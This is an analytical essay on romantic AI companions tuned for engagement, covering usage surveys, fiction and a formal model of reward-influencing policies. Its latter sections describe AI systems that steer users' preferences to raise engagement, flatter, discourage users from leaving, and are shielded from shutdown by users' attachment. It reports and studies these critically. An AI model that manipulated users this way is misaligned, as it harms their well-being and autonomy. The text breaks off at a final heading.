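# Romantic AI companions tuned for engagement: attachment, changed preferences and the comparison with wireheading

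## The feared product and the three claims behind it

An AI companion is a chatbot or avatar that a person uses for a lasting personal relationship, as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. Some companions are apps sold for this purpose, while others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people have ended up using this way. A particular worry about romantic companions is that a company will use machine learning to tune one until its user can hardly stop talking to it, and that the user will slowly come to want different things without being any better off.

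Suppose a man in his thirties downloads such a partner after a breakup. It answers within a second at any hour and can bring up his sister's name or a bad week at work from two years ago. Every night the company's software analyses which messages he answered at once that day, where his replies got shorter, and which goodbye he took back to stay another half hour. By morning the partner has shifted a little towards whatever kept him talking. That could be praise or a flash of jealousy, and he gets more of it without anyone at the company having to choose it. After a year he has stopped going on dates and does not miss them.

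No known product does all of this. Several do parts of it, and the parts are not exotic.

### How a language model becomes a partner

An AI companion runs on a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. The persona is mostly a hidden description that the app places before the user's first message, giving the character's name, history, temper and way of speaking. The model then writes the replies that such a character would give. A company can also train the model on sample conversations until it adopts the character's manner without the description.

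The model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app stores old chats, or short notes on them, and gives the model the relevant ones when the user returns. A companion can ask how a job interview went because the app has just given it a note about the interview. For voice, one program turns the user's speech into text and another reads the reply aloud, though newer models handle sound directly. The avatar is a picture or animated figure that accompanies the words. Many romantic companions also send generated pictures and videos and take voice calls, according to *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a report from two American institutes that promote marriage and family life.

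Some people build their own AI partners. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, whom it calls Vera, who began using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She came to like Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and by November 2025 she and a customised version of it, which she calls Theodore, had declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Tait also describes a software engineer called Rob, who wrote his own platform that runs several language models at once. He sometimes holds voice chats with his AI girlfriend while driving.

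Vera's case is a reason to define companions by how people use them. Willoughby and colleagues use the term "AI romantic companion" only for chatbots designed to act like a romantic or sexual partner, a definition that would exclude Theodore.

Companies can earn money from a companion through subscriptions, piecemeal sales of intimacy or advertising, which create somewhat different incentives. A subscription rewards retention, the share of users still active a given number of days after first use. Because the company pays for the computing behind every reply, the ideal subscriber renews each month and talks in moderation. Selling intimacy piecemeal creates a stronger incentive to deepen the relationship, because income grows as it deepens. Replika, one of the older companion apps, has kept its romantic mode for paying users, and an app can also charge for explicit pictures, voice messages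 or virtual gifts. Advertising comes closest to the incentive in the imagined case, since each further minute of talk gives the company more time to show advertisements.

Willoughby and colleagues write that developers have designed companions to nudge users towards compulsive attachment and spending more time with them. That may be true of some companions, but the researchers assume it, and a survey of users cannot show what developers intended.

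### How many people use one

Published figures for adults run from about one in twenty-five to one in three, largely because the surveys asked about different things.

The high figures come from broad questions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults before enrolling them in a trial. In the previous year, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. In the United States, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27 percent of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Using AI for any one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself, was enough to qualify.

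Narrower questions produce much lower figures. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 10 percent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. The Elon figures are compatible with this. Of Elon's companion users, 20 percent had turned to AI for company when lonely and 9 percent had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5 and 2.5 percent of American adults online.

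Young people report far more use. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 percent had used AI as a companion, though not necessarily a romantic one (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among American teenagers, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, according to a 2025 Common Sense Media report (cited in Davidson 2026, *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions*). Willoughby and colleagues found that 15 percent of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. They also cite a separate Gallup survey in which 10 percent of people aged 18 to 28 had used one as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

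Some of these numbers are doubtful. An earlier report by the same two institutes put romantic use at one in five American adults, five times the share who told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship of any kind. Part of the gap may be due to people who had tried romantic chatbots but didn't regularly use them, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Pew's lower figure is the safer estimate for adults as a whole because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of addresses. Romantic use probably involves a few percent of American adults and perhaps one in ten of those in their twenties.

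Most of this happens on general assistants. Kirk and colleagues report 68 percent for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5 percent for AI built for companionship. Only 33 percent of the sample had used AI in this way, so these must be shares of that third, and dedicated companions would then reach fewer than 2 in 100 British adults. The American pattern is similar. Among Elon's companion users, 83 percent had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. The tables to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that only 1 percent named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. But none of these surveys breaks down romantic use by product, and dedicated apps may well have a larger share of it.

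### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry about the man whose partner is adjusted every night contains at least three claims, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, length of conversations and days on which the user returns. Engagement optimisation is training or selecting a system to raise those measures. **The selection claim** is that this favours behaviour that creates attachment, whether or not any designer intended it. If a company tries many variants and keeps the ones that bring people back, and if people come back to what they are attached to, then the surviving variants will tend to be the ones that create attachment. Kirk and colleagues describe a related route that does not depend on engagement targets. Developers typically train models to win human approval in brief, isolated exchanges,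 but people then use those models for months. Behaviour that charms users at first can therefore get into the product without anyone having checked its effect over weeks of use. The selection claim could still be false. People might return to a companion because it is funny or useful, and they might drop one that clings.

**The preference claim** is that using a companion changes what users want, beyond the attachment to the companion itself. They come to rank other things differently, for instance by losing interest in dating or by expecting a human partner never to disagree. Half of the romantic-companion users in the survey by Willoughby and colleagues wished that their real partner behaved more like the AI. We would expect such answers if the claim were true, but people who were already unhappy with their partner would give the same answer. Because they were surveyed only once, the results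 can't show whether the wish came before or after they started using the AI.

**The welfare claim** is that users end up worse off by standards they would accept. A user's regret over lost friends, sleep or money is strong but not conclusive evidence of such harm. A critic's view that loving a machine is undignified does not by itself show it. The welfare claim is harder to test than the other two because users whose preferences have changed may judge the result by their new preferences.

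Each of these claims can hold while the next one fails. Engagement tuning could produce intense attachment in people whose other wants stay the same. A widower who wanted company in the evenings before he downloaded the app may want the same thing now that he has it. Wants can also change without loss, as they do when people move abroad or have children, and many are glad of the change afterwards. A later step can also occur without the one before it. Someone can lose sleep and savings to a companion while wanting all along to stop, and so be harmed even though what they want on reflection hasn't changed. Vera's attachment grew out of ordinary use of a general assistant, so attachment doesn't prove that anyone tuned for it.

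This is why evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. Experiments in which a company changes its training target and tracks users' behavior provide evidence about selection. Testing the preference claim requires measuring what people want before and after exposure, with a comparison group. Testing the welfare claim requires following users long enough for harms and benefits to appear, and asking about their friends and sleep as well as the app.

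Discussions of these claims often borrow two terms, wireheading and superstimulus. Wireheading means getting the feeling or signal of reward directly, without the good it normally tracks. The word goes back to experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes. With a companion, the signal would be the feeling of being loved, and the missing good would be a person who loves the user. A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does, as when a nesting bird leaves its own egg to sit on a bigger dummy. The superstimulus comparison is milder because it requires only that a companion exaggerate the cues of affection people already respond to.

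Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but Kirk and colleagues cite research in which people keep wanting things they like less and less. If companions had that effect, the preference claim would be true in an unpleasant way, because users would want their companions more while enjoying them less.

### What exists in December 2026

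Existing apps already offer constant availability, voice, pictures, a custom avatar and a persona that lasts for years. Their memory is patchier than in the imagined case. They store a great deal, but the model works only with what the software retrieves for each reply, and the software can miss things. The relationship has no natural end, as Davidson notes, although the company can end it at any time by withdrawing the product.

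Behaviour that invites a bond is also common outside companion apps. Kirk and colleagues call it relationship-seeking, which includes self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of personal investment in the user. They used a language model to rate 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 on this behaviour from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Companies have also optimised companion chatbots for engagement, using records of behaviour across their users.

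No known romantic companion has the feared product's nightly adjustment to one man. Existing companions adapt to individuals in milder ways, which the user partly controls. The app feeds stored notes back to the model, and the user can give it instructions. In the Elon survey, 28 percent of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 16 percent had customised its personality. In the feared product, the company would control the adaptation, tuning the companion separately for each user and using that user's engagement as the measure of success. Building it would not require a new invention. Social media feeds have for years used each person's past behaviour to choose what that person sees next, and a companion app could choose among several drafts of a reply in the same way.

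## What speculative fiction proposes, and what a story can show

Storytellers imagined artificial lovers long before anyone could build one. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the sculptor Pygmalion despairs of the women around him, carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. A goddess then brings her to life. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Lovotics* (2025), an essay on the history of AI companionship, describes her as the ideal spouse for such a man because she wants him and wants whatever he wants.

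Later writers kept the artificial spouse but changed who made it. Their stories are useful as thought experiments. In each one, someone or something shapes the partner or the pleasure for a purpose. Any harm comes from deception, the loss of other people or a change in what the lover wants. Surprisingly few of the stories involve a company that wants its customers to keep talking.

### Partners who fit too well

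In Lester del Rey's story "Helen O'Loy" (1938), two bachelors, Dave and Phil, order a household robot in the shape of a woman. Dave leaves her in front of a broadcast set, where she watches several love stories, and she greets him that evening with a kiss. He is appalled and moves out, but later marries her and lives happily with her for decades. When he dies, she asks Phil to switch her off.

Dave and Phil ordered Helen as a cook and cleaner. An essay on artificial women in the magazine Strange Horizons describes how she learns romance from the broadcasts and from Phil's collection of sentimental novels, and how Dave then spends three hours trying to lecture her out of it. Her love came from the material she learned from, without anyone tuning her for it, much as Vera's Theodore grew out of an ordinary assistant. Nobody deceives Dave either, since he unpacked her himself. If anyone loses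 by the arrangement, it is Phil, who never marries because "there was only one Helen O'Loy". Del Rey presents this as devotion, but Helen also displaces a human partner in Phil's life, even though he never had her to himself.

Tomas Bjartur's "Customer Satisfaction Opportunities" is a modern, comic story about the same mechanism. According to *Tomas Bjartur the Last Prodigy*, an April 2026 appreciation of his fiction, the narrator is an AI model that watches a restaurant's security cameras for ways to improve business. Its makers trained it cheaply on a lot of amateur romance fiction, and it keeps slipping into the voice of a swooning romantic novelist. Both stories offer an alternative to the selection claim, which is that a machine might court people simply because it was given so much writing about courtship.

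In Ira Levin's novel *The Stepford Wives* (1972), the optimisation is deliberate. The men of a small Connecticut town murder their wives and replace them with docile robots who love housework. The men's club optimises the robots for obedience and looks. The Strange Horizons essay identifies a subtler harm, which the murders tend to overshadow. Walter, the heroine's husband, arrives in town as a supporter of women's liberation. Well before he has a robot, he is calling his wife hysterical and complaining that she wears too little lipstick. The prospect of a compliant wife has changed what he expects from his real one, which is a small, clear example of the preference claim.

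Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined an enormously powerful AI without malice in his story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009). The AI sets out to make people happy and concludes that men and women make each other only moderately happy. It moves the men to one planet and the women to another, and gives everyone a partner designed for them. The protagonist, who has a wife and daughter, meets the woman designed for him and is horrified, not least because she appeals to him so much.

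In Yudkowsky's story, the AI optimises for human happiness, which sounds better than optimising for time spent in an app. It also tells the man what it has done. He stands to lose his family, and then his wish to have them back. The AI only has to put a better-fitting partner within reach and wait, without altering his mind directly, because no ordinary wife can compete with somebody designed around him. Yudkowsky calls this a failure in his title, but a reader who thinks that only happiness matters will have trouble explaining why.

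A companion that fits its user well can also meet a need that other people have failed to meet. Allee Mead's novella *Isaac* follows Elanor, who lost a parent early and grew up expecting the people she loved to be taken from her. A reviewer in Strange Horizons finds it unsurprising that she might seek company from someone "who she knows cannot be snatched away", and praises Mead for exploring emotional reliance on AI without judging Elanor. Elanor craves human company but people keep refusing it, so the companion displaces very little. She would be wrong to trust an existing product to stay, because the company can withdraw it.

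### Pleasure by wire and attachment by patch

Larry Niven wrote about artificial pleasure without a partner. In his story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), a man starves to death in his apartment while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's future has many such "wireheads", who pay for the surgery and plug themselves in, although this man turns out to have been murdered. In the novel *Ringworld* (1970), Niven added the tasp, a device that produces the same pleasure from a distance, without surgery or the target's consent. An alien on the expedition carries one and uses it to control a dangerous crewmate.

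The ordinary wirehead buys the wire and uses it to maximise his own pleasure directly. He knows exactly what the wire is, so he isn't deceived. He is harmed because his desires change so completely that he stops caring about food, and he loses other people as a result. The tasp's owner can use pleasure to control someone else, by deciding when it comes and making it depend on good behaviour. A companion that acted warmly when its user stayed and coolly when he left would work like a weak tasp. It would be less like the wire, which gives the same pleasure whatever the wirehead does.

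In Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), a company wants to change the companion's desires rather than the customer's. Ana and Derek are raising digients, digital beings that learn as children do, and need money to keep the digients going after the firm that created them has closed. Another firm offers to pay for copies of the digients. It would edit the copies' "reward maps", which determine what a digient enjoys, so that they come to love its customers. Ana also considers a job that would require her to wear a drug patch that would deepen her attachment to her employer's digients.

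A customer of that firm would get a partner who really loved him, which removes the most common objection to AI romance. If anyone is wronged, it is the digient, who would love whomever the firm had sold it to. Ana's patch would change a human's feelings instead. She would know what the drug did, when it was working and what she was getting in return, and she could turn the job down. The main difference between her and the man whose partner changes a little every night is that he would never get the chance to refuse, though his attachment might grow just as strong.

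### Fans, feeds and the profit in frustration

*God-Shaped Hole*, by the pseudonymous writer Zero HP Lovecraft, is the story that comes closest to the business of engagement. The narrator owns an expensive sex robot called Emily. Her own conversation is poor, so he uses a service named Pygmalion, on which strangers operate her body remotely for tips. One night a stranger's performance frightens and arouses him until he loses consciousness, and he discovers a response he had never suspected in himself.

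Pygmalion's algorithm chooses which performers the narrator sees. It is designed to maximise engagement, because engaged users become paying users and stay. He understands this, and observes that the service "promises sexual satisfaction but it profits from sexual frustration". Yet he loses himself in the list of performers, and apologises for it as soon as he has finished browsing. Since knowing how the system works doesn't protect him, the harm must lie mainly in his desires rather than in deception. The service has a financial incentive to leave them unsatisfied, and after that night it may have changed them for good.

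His theory of the business may be wrong. A restaurant also profits from hunger, but it does so by feeding people, who are hungry again the next day. A company gains from frustrating its customers only if satisfied ones would leave. They plausibly would leave a service that helps people find a spouse, but this is much less obvious for a companion, whose contented user may come back every evening for years. Optimising for engagement could therefore produce a satisfying partner or a tormenting one, depending on which keeps people talking, and we can't tell from a story which it would be.

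*God-Shaped Hole* also contains a mock documentary about a bar that hires out robot lovers. If customers are too shy to choose, software picks a robot for them based on their blushes and pupils. A professor explains that the newer models are less predictable because nobody wants a lover who only obeys. One customer adds that a slavish robot might teach her to treat real people badly. The industry in the story has found that submission bores people, so it now builds in a measured amount of resistance. An AI partner tuned on behaviour might likewise learn to pick quarrels if quarrels brought people back, although people often worry that AI partners will spoil their users by agreeing with everything.

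*The Company Man*, also by Bjartur, is narrated by someone who does this kind of tuning. He improves reinforcement learning, a method of training software by rewarding its successes, for a short-video platform. He describes his colleagues as among the nicest and smartest people one could meet, but he needs a habit of ironic detachment to feel comfortable with what their combined work does to a large part of humanity. In this account, nobody has to wish users ill, because each engineer is improving a number that is only distantly connected to anyone's life.

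*Harbor Point* (Tomás B., 2025), a story published on the forum LessWrong, depicts a woman's attachment to an AI companion without a scheming company or an engagement target. Taylor, a 31-year-old designer, has left her job because a colleague she loved got engaged to someone else, and has moved home while her mother is in hospital with psychotic depression. She gets ChatGPT to play Ethan, the hero of a television drama she adored as a teenager, and after weeks of daily chats she is in love with him. Her feelings are already cooling when she catches her mother, now back home, tapping at her phone during a film. The next morning, Taylor's father finds her mother dead at the beach where she swam every day.

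Taylor is heartbroken when she turns to the chatbot, and the bereavement comes only at the end. She does the last of the optimising herself by describing the man she wants. The makers of the series had already invented a charming outsider and cast an extraordinarily beautiful actor. Fans then spent years writing their own stories about him, in which, Taylor admits, he came even closer to a pure object of desire. She compares him with the women in the videos that men watch. By that comparison, Ethan is a superstimulus that amateur writers produced for pleasure.

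Taylor's love differs from wireheading in one respect, because she cares which character she is with, while a wirehead would not care which wire he used. When a friend's example tempts her to try a second character, a cold aristocrat called Lucianus, she enjoys it but then feels overwhelming guilt towards Ethan. She therefore has something more than a craving for a feeling, even though there is nobody to betray.

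Her wishes recover fairly well, and by the end she is thinking about dating again, perhaps someone with "that distinct advantage of being real". She blames herself for the harm done when time with Ethan displaced time with her mother. She had worried about her mother's cold-water swims and bought her a watch with a timer, but spent her mornings with Ethan instead of going along to watch. She now thinks she should have gone, even against her mother's wishes. Tomás B., who is probably the same writer as Bjartur, calls the story an attempted spiritual sequel to "The Liar and the Scold" (2022).

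In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man whose marriage has ended, falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his computer's operating system. She comes to love hundreds of others as well, outgrows him and finally leaves with the other systems. Her development follows her own interests and isn't aimed at keeping Theodore. Her departure hurts him but also sends him back to his human friends. By contrast, a companion optimised for engagement would be very unlikely to leave, and its optimisation would favour keeping him from leaving, so it would offer him no such ending. The film still shows AI displacing human contact in the background, where, as the Institute of Network Cultures points out, the crowds are too busy talking to their own AIs to notice anyone.

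### What a story can show

A story can show that a mechanism is conceivable, which is useful when people disagree about whether a harm even makes sense. "Failed Utopia #4-2" depicts harm without a lie, so it challenges the belief that harm always requires one. *The Company Man* similarly challenges the idea that a bad outcome needs a bad actor. But a story doesn't establish that its mechanism would work, because the writer can skip the step at which the real process would fail. Niven didn't have to show that a tasp could be built, and Lovecraft didn't have to show that frustrated customers stay longer than contented ones.

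Stories can also convey how a harm feels from the inside. LessWrong's *Fiction* page, an index of stories published there, opens with a remark by Yudkowsky: "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience." In several of these works, the harm feels like happiness. Taylor laughs at her phone in front of her parents, and her mother sees that she is in love and assumes she has a boyfriend in San Francisco. If real companions did harm of this kind, asking users or their families whether the users were happy would not reveal it.

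The reader of *Harbor Point* sees the harm largely because the author made it visible. The mother dies the morning after the scene with the phone, which makes weeks of texting look like fatal neglect. Very few people who spend their mornings on something trivial lose a parent because of it. The death gives the story its force, but it isn't evidence of how often AI romance ends badly.

Yudkowsky treated this kind of inference as an error in "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), and Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, later wrote "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight" (2010). LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* page lists both essays. The distinction in Dai's title is useful. An invented case can suggest what to look for, but it can't count as a real instance, because the writer chose the outcome.

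Writers also choose whom to write about, and it is hard to build a plot around contented people. Taylor sorts the women in her online group for AI boyfriends into several types, and suspects that the largest consists of women with real partners who treat it as a game. Her friend, who is married to an engineer, is one of them, but she gets only a few lines in a story that is mostly about Taylor. Taylor's guess and her mother's death are both fictional, so neither is evidence, but the story shows that fiction can treat its subject fairly while giving little space to the typical case.

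A product that resembles an earlier story also doesn't confirm it, because the people who build these products know the stories. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could converse aloud, in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". One of the voices sounded very much like Scarlett Johansson, who had played Samantha in Jonze's *Her*, and the company withdrew it after she objected. Such borrowing goes back to the first chatbot, ELIZA (1966), which Joseph Weizenbaum named after the heroine of George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*. Some of the likeness between fiction and fact is therefore imitation, and Jonze deserves less credit for predicting these products than he sometimes gets.

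Critics have most often complained that such stories recycle old fears about women, lust and machines. Beverly Friend called "Helen O'Loy" "a blatant statement of woman as mere appendage to man", and Peter Nicholls considered it a classic of sexist science fiction. It has nevertheless been reprinted twenty-three times in English. In Cliff Richard's 1959 hit "Living Doll", the singer plans to lock his doll in a trunk so that no other man can steal her. The narrator of *God-Shaped Hole* praises Emily as "a woman with none of the downsides". Dominick Grace has defended del Rey by arguing that Phil is an unreliable narrator with adolescent tastes, and that Helen can serve as a warning about what such men would build. That reading is fair, but it still treats Helen as an illustration of what is wrong with the men.

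The complaint weakens any argument from the number of these stories since Ovid, because stories that descend from the same myth are not independent evidence that the danger is real. It is a much weaker objection to the mechanisms, which would work just as well on a woman. *Harbor Point* is about a woman and her artificial boyfriend, and the Institute of Network Cultures reports that most members of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI say they are women.

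A harder version of the complaint is that these stories' fear of displacement rests on the assumption that the displaced human relationship was worth having. One of the customers in Lovecraft's mock documentary has left a marriage that revolved around her husband's needs and goals, and she doesn't want another partner with needs of his own. Lovecraft satirizes her, but a woman in her position could reasonably answer that she has lost nothing she misses. Showing that she was wrong would require knowing what she might otherwise have had.

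## How a system rewarded for engagement can come to change what users want

The narrator of *God-Shaped Hole* believes that his service profits from frustrating him, but Lovecraft did not need to explain how software would arrive at that strategy. A small mathematical model can show how, assuming only that messages can change the user and that the system's score adds up over time.

### A user who can change

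Let *s* stand for the user's state on a given day, including his mood, habits, attachments and wants. Each day the companion sends some messages, *a*. The number of messages he sends back, *e*(*s*, *a*), depends on both his state and what he receives. The companion's messages also help to determine his state on the next day. Over a horizon of *T* days, total engagement is

Total engagement, *E*, is the sum of each day's engagement, *e*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), from day *t* = 1 to day *T*. Here *s*ₜ is the user's state on day *t*, and *a*ₜ is the set of messages the companion sends that day. Each day's state depends on the state and messages of the day before.

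The companion's first messages affect this sum through how much the user writes that day and, by changing his state, how much he writes on every later day. A policy is a rule for what to send in each state. One policy can achieve a higher total than another by getting fewer messages from the user now but bringing about a state in which he writes more. If training finds the policy with the highest total, that policy will be of this kind whenever such a state exists, the companion's messages can produce it, and enough days remain to make up for the lost messages.

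Suppose a user would send a companion 10 messages a day indefinitely if it only made ordinary conversation. A cultivating policy instead spends the first ten days making him dependent, perhaps by steering the talk away from his friends. He finds this slightly tiresome and sends only 8 messages a day during that period, but from the eleventh day on he sends 20.

| Horizon | Ordinary conversation | Cultivating policy |
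|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 8 |
| 10 days | 100 | 80 |
| 12 days | 120 | 120 |
| 30 days | 300 | 480 |

The cultivating policy is 20 messages behind after ten days and then gains 10 a day, so it catches up on day 12. Giving later days less weight makes little difference. Over an unlimited horizon, the cultivating policy still comes out ahead unless each day counts for less than about 84 percent of the day before.

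Each message can also be given a welfare value. If a message in the ordinary state does the user 1 unit of good, 30 days of ordinary conversation are worth +300 to him. If a message in the dependent state does him half a unit of harm, because he loses sleep or an evening with a friend, the cultivating policy is worth 80 − 200, or −120. But if the ten tiresome days instead taught him to talk honestly about himself, and each later message does him 2 units of good, the policy is worth 80 + 800, or +880. Engagement is 480 in both cases, and *E* has no term for welfare, so training rewards them equally. The argument therefore leaves open whether the more engaged state is bad, but it shows that an engagement objective gives no protection if it is.

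In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. They start from the standard mathematical model of an agent making decisions over time, and let the person's way of scoring the agent's actions depend on a "cognitive state" that those actions can change. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which loses the AI 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points for each one after that, so converting him gives the AI a net gain from the third step onwards.

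Their theorem covers a person with two possible cognitive states and a one-way switch between them. If the average score available after the switch is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will influence the person when the horizon is long enough. The worked example meets this condition, because 20 messages a day beats 10 and the one-off loss of 20 messages matters less with each extra day. The theorem assumes that the person's preferences at each moment determine the score for that moment. Engagement fits this assumption, since what a user writes on a given day depends on what he wants that day.

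A chatbot's messages can influence even a user who reasons well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who revises his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A chatbot biased towards agreeing with him could still make him very confident in a false idea. This could happen even when the chatbot made no false claims, and even when he knew it might be sycophantic. The model covers beliefs rather than wants, but it makes the assumption that users can be changed easier to accept.

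### How short-sighted training acquires a long horizon

According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), existing reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only people's immediate preferences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise argues that training on short-term ratings can overlook a gradual loss of skills, social ties and control over one's life. A system trained one reply at a time seems unlikely to learn the cultivating policy, which receives less reward than ordinary conversation on each of its first ten days.

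Choosing between versions of a companion can favour behaviour that training on individual replies would never reward, because the choice depends on results over a longer period. Suppose a company trains six versions one reply at a time and keeps the one with the best retention after a month. One version happens to do slightly more to change what its users want, so they write a little less in the first week but are more likely to still be using it in the fourth. The company keeps that version, although it never scored a single reply for its effect a month later.

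Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the effect in very simple programs. In one test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains it half a point on the current move, but cooperating gains it a full point on the next. A program that learns only from its present reward should defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each program was still trained only on its present reward.

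A longer selection horizon does not fully explain the cooperation, because some populations learned to cooperate even when selection took place after every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off. The researchers suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to score well when selection happens. They therefore ran a control in which a different outer procedure adjusted the programs to raise their total reward over the last few steps. Cooperation then appeared only when that total covered more than one step, which is better evidence that the longer horizon can come from outside the program's own training.

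They also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article on a topic increased the reader's interest in that topic, and readers used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With selection between recommenders, predictions became more accurate, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The readership also changed faster, usually until only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built changeable interests into the model, so the result can't show that real readers change in the same way. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent gained by shifting their readers. At lower accuracy, selection was associated with less shift than ordinary training.

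The proposed remedy was to keep moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that another program gets the later benefit of what it does. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender. For an AI companion, it would mean giving each user a different version every day or so, which is hard to combine with a persona meant to last for years.

Selecting between versions is probably a weak way to optimise for engagement in practice. It can only keep behaviour that appears in one of the versions, and a company that tests six a month may never produce one that changes what users want. The version that wins a month's trial also may not be the one that would earn the most engagement over several years. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses trials that compare two recommendation algorithms on a service's existing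 users. The new algorithm has not yet changed which kinds of people use the service, so its results in the trial can differ from its results once the mix of users has settled.

Some developers build the long horizon into the objective. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that recommends Pins, the images people save on Pinterest. Its ideal objective counts how often, over successive recommendations, the user comes back and is active within a set time, with later returns given less weight. This is the sum *E* with return visits in place of messages. The system can't observe a user's whole future during training, so it predicts what he will do after opening a Pin and uses that prediction instead. A user who doesn't open the Pin never enters what the paper calls the "rabbit hole".

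A longer training horizon, which critics of short-sighted training often ask for, does not help if the system still maximises engagement. The cultivating policy gets less engagement over one day but more over thirty, so a longer horizon favours it. *Long-term Measurements* instead proposes changing the reward itself, by measuring effects such as the loss of skills and including them. Someone then has to decide which changes in a person count as losses.

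### Which of a person's preferences to serve

A company that stopped training its companion for engagement and trained it to give users what they want would still have to decide which wants to serve, because they can change. A man who downloads an AI partner after a breakup may want to meet someone at first and no longer want to a year later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for cases where preferences change and find a serious fault in each.

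The company could judge each day by the preferences Bob has that day, which is the objective that rewarded turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Judging the whole year by his preferences at the end is worse, because it ignores every earlier objection as long as he ends up content. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished replies, resembles this second objective. They suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

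Serving only what a user wanted at the start can go wrong too, though it seems safer. If he downloaded the app in a bitter week when he had sworn never to date again, the companion would hold him to that vow after he had got over it. Serving his first wishes could also change him. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. An AI that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

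Another option is to use the preferences he would have developed without the AI. That rules out helping him become wiser than he would have been on his own, and it requires knowing how he would have turned out. A stricter rule would let the AI please him only in ways that don't affect how his preferences develop, but in most of the paper's examples this allows it to do almost nothing. Making the AI consider only the next moment also fails because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately, as when clickbait gets a click before it loses the reader's trust. The company could also declare one set of preferences correct, but it would then be deciding for him which preferences count.

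The last proposal, the paper's own, allows the AI to act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every person the user might become. But Bob and the conspiracy theorist he might become disagree so much that the AI isn't allowed to do anything for either of them.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can judge two such cases differently even when the numbers are the same. Most parents would approve if the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. The mathematics can therefore be used to identify an incentive to change someone, but not to determine whether the change is an improvement or how much the changed person's approval should count.

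Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call the harmful cases "social reward hacking". Reward hacking means raising a system's score in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape what the user wants and perceives in ways that raise its short-term rewards, for instance through longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. Because the definition includes this harm, a companion that taught its user to talk honestly would not count, even if the user then sent twice as many messages.

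Kirk and colleagues give the examples of flattery and of emotional tactics that discourage people from ending the relationship. They consider the problem most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, since there is no attacker to look for. They also mention the grief of users whose companions a company has altered or shut down, and suggest that strong feelings can in effect protect a system from being switched off. This seems right, though such grief, like Vera's love for Theodore, doesn't show that anyone tuned a system to produce it.

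### Models trained to please simulated users

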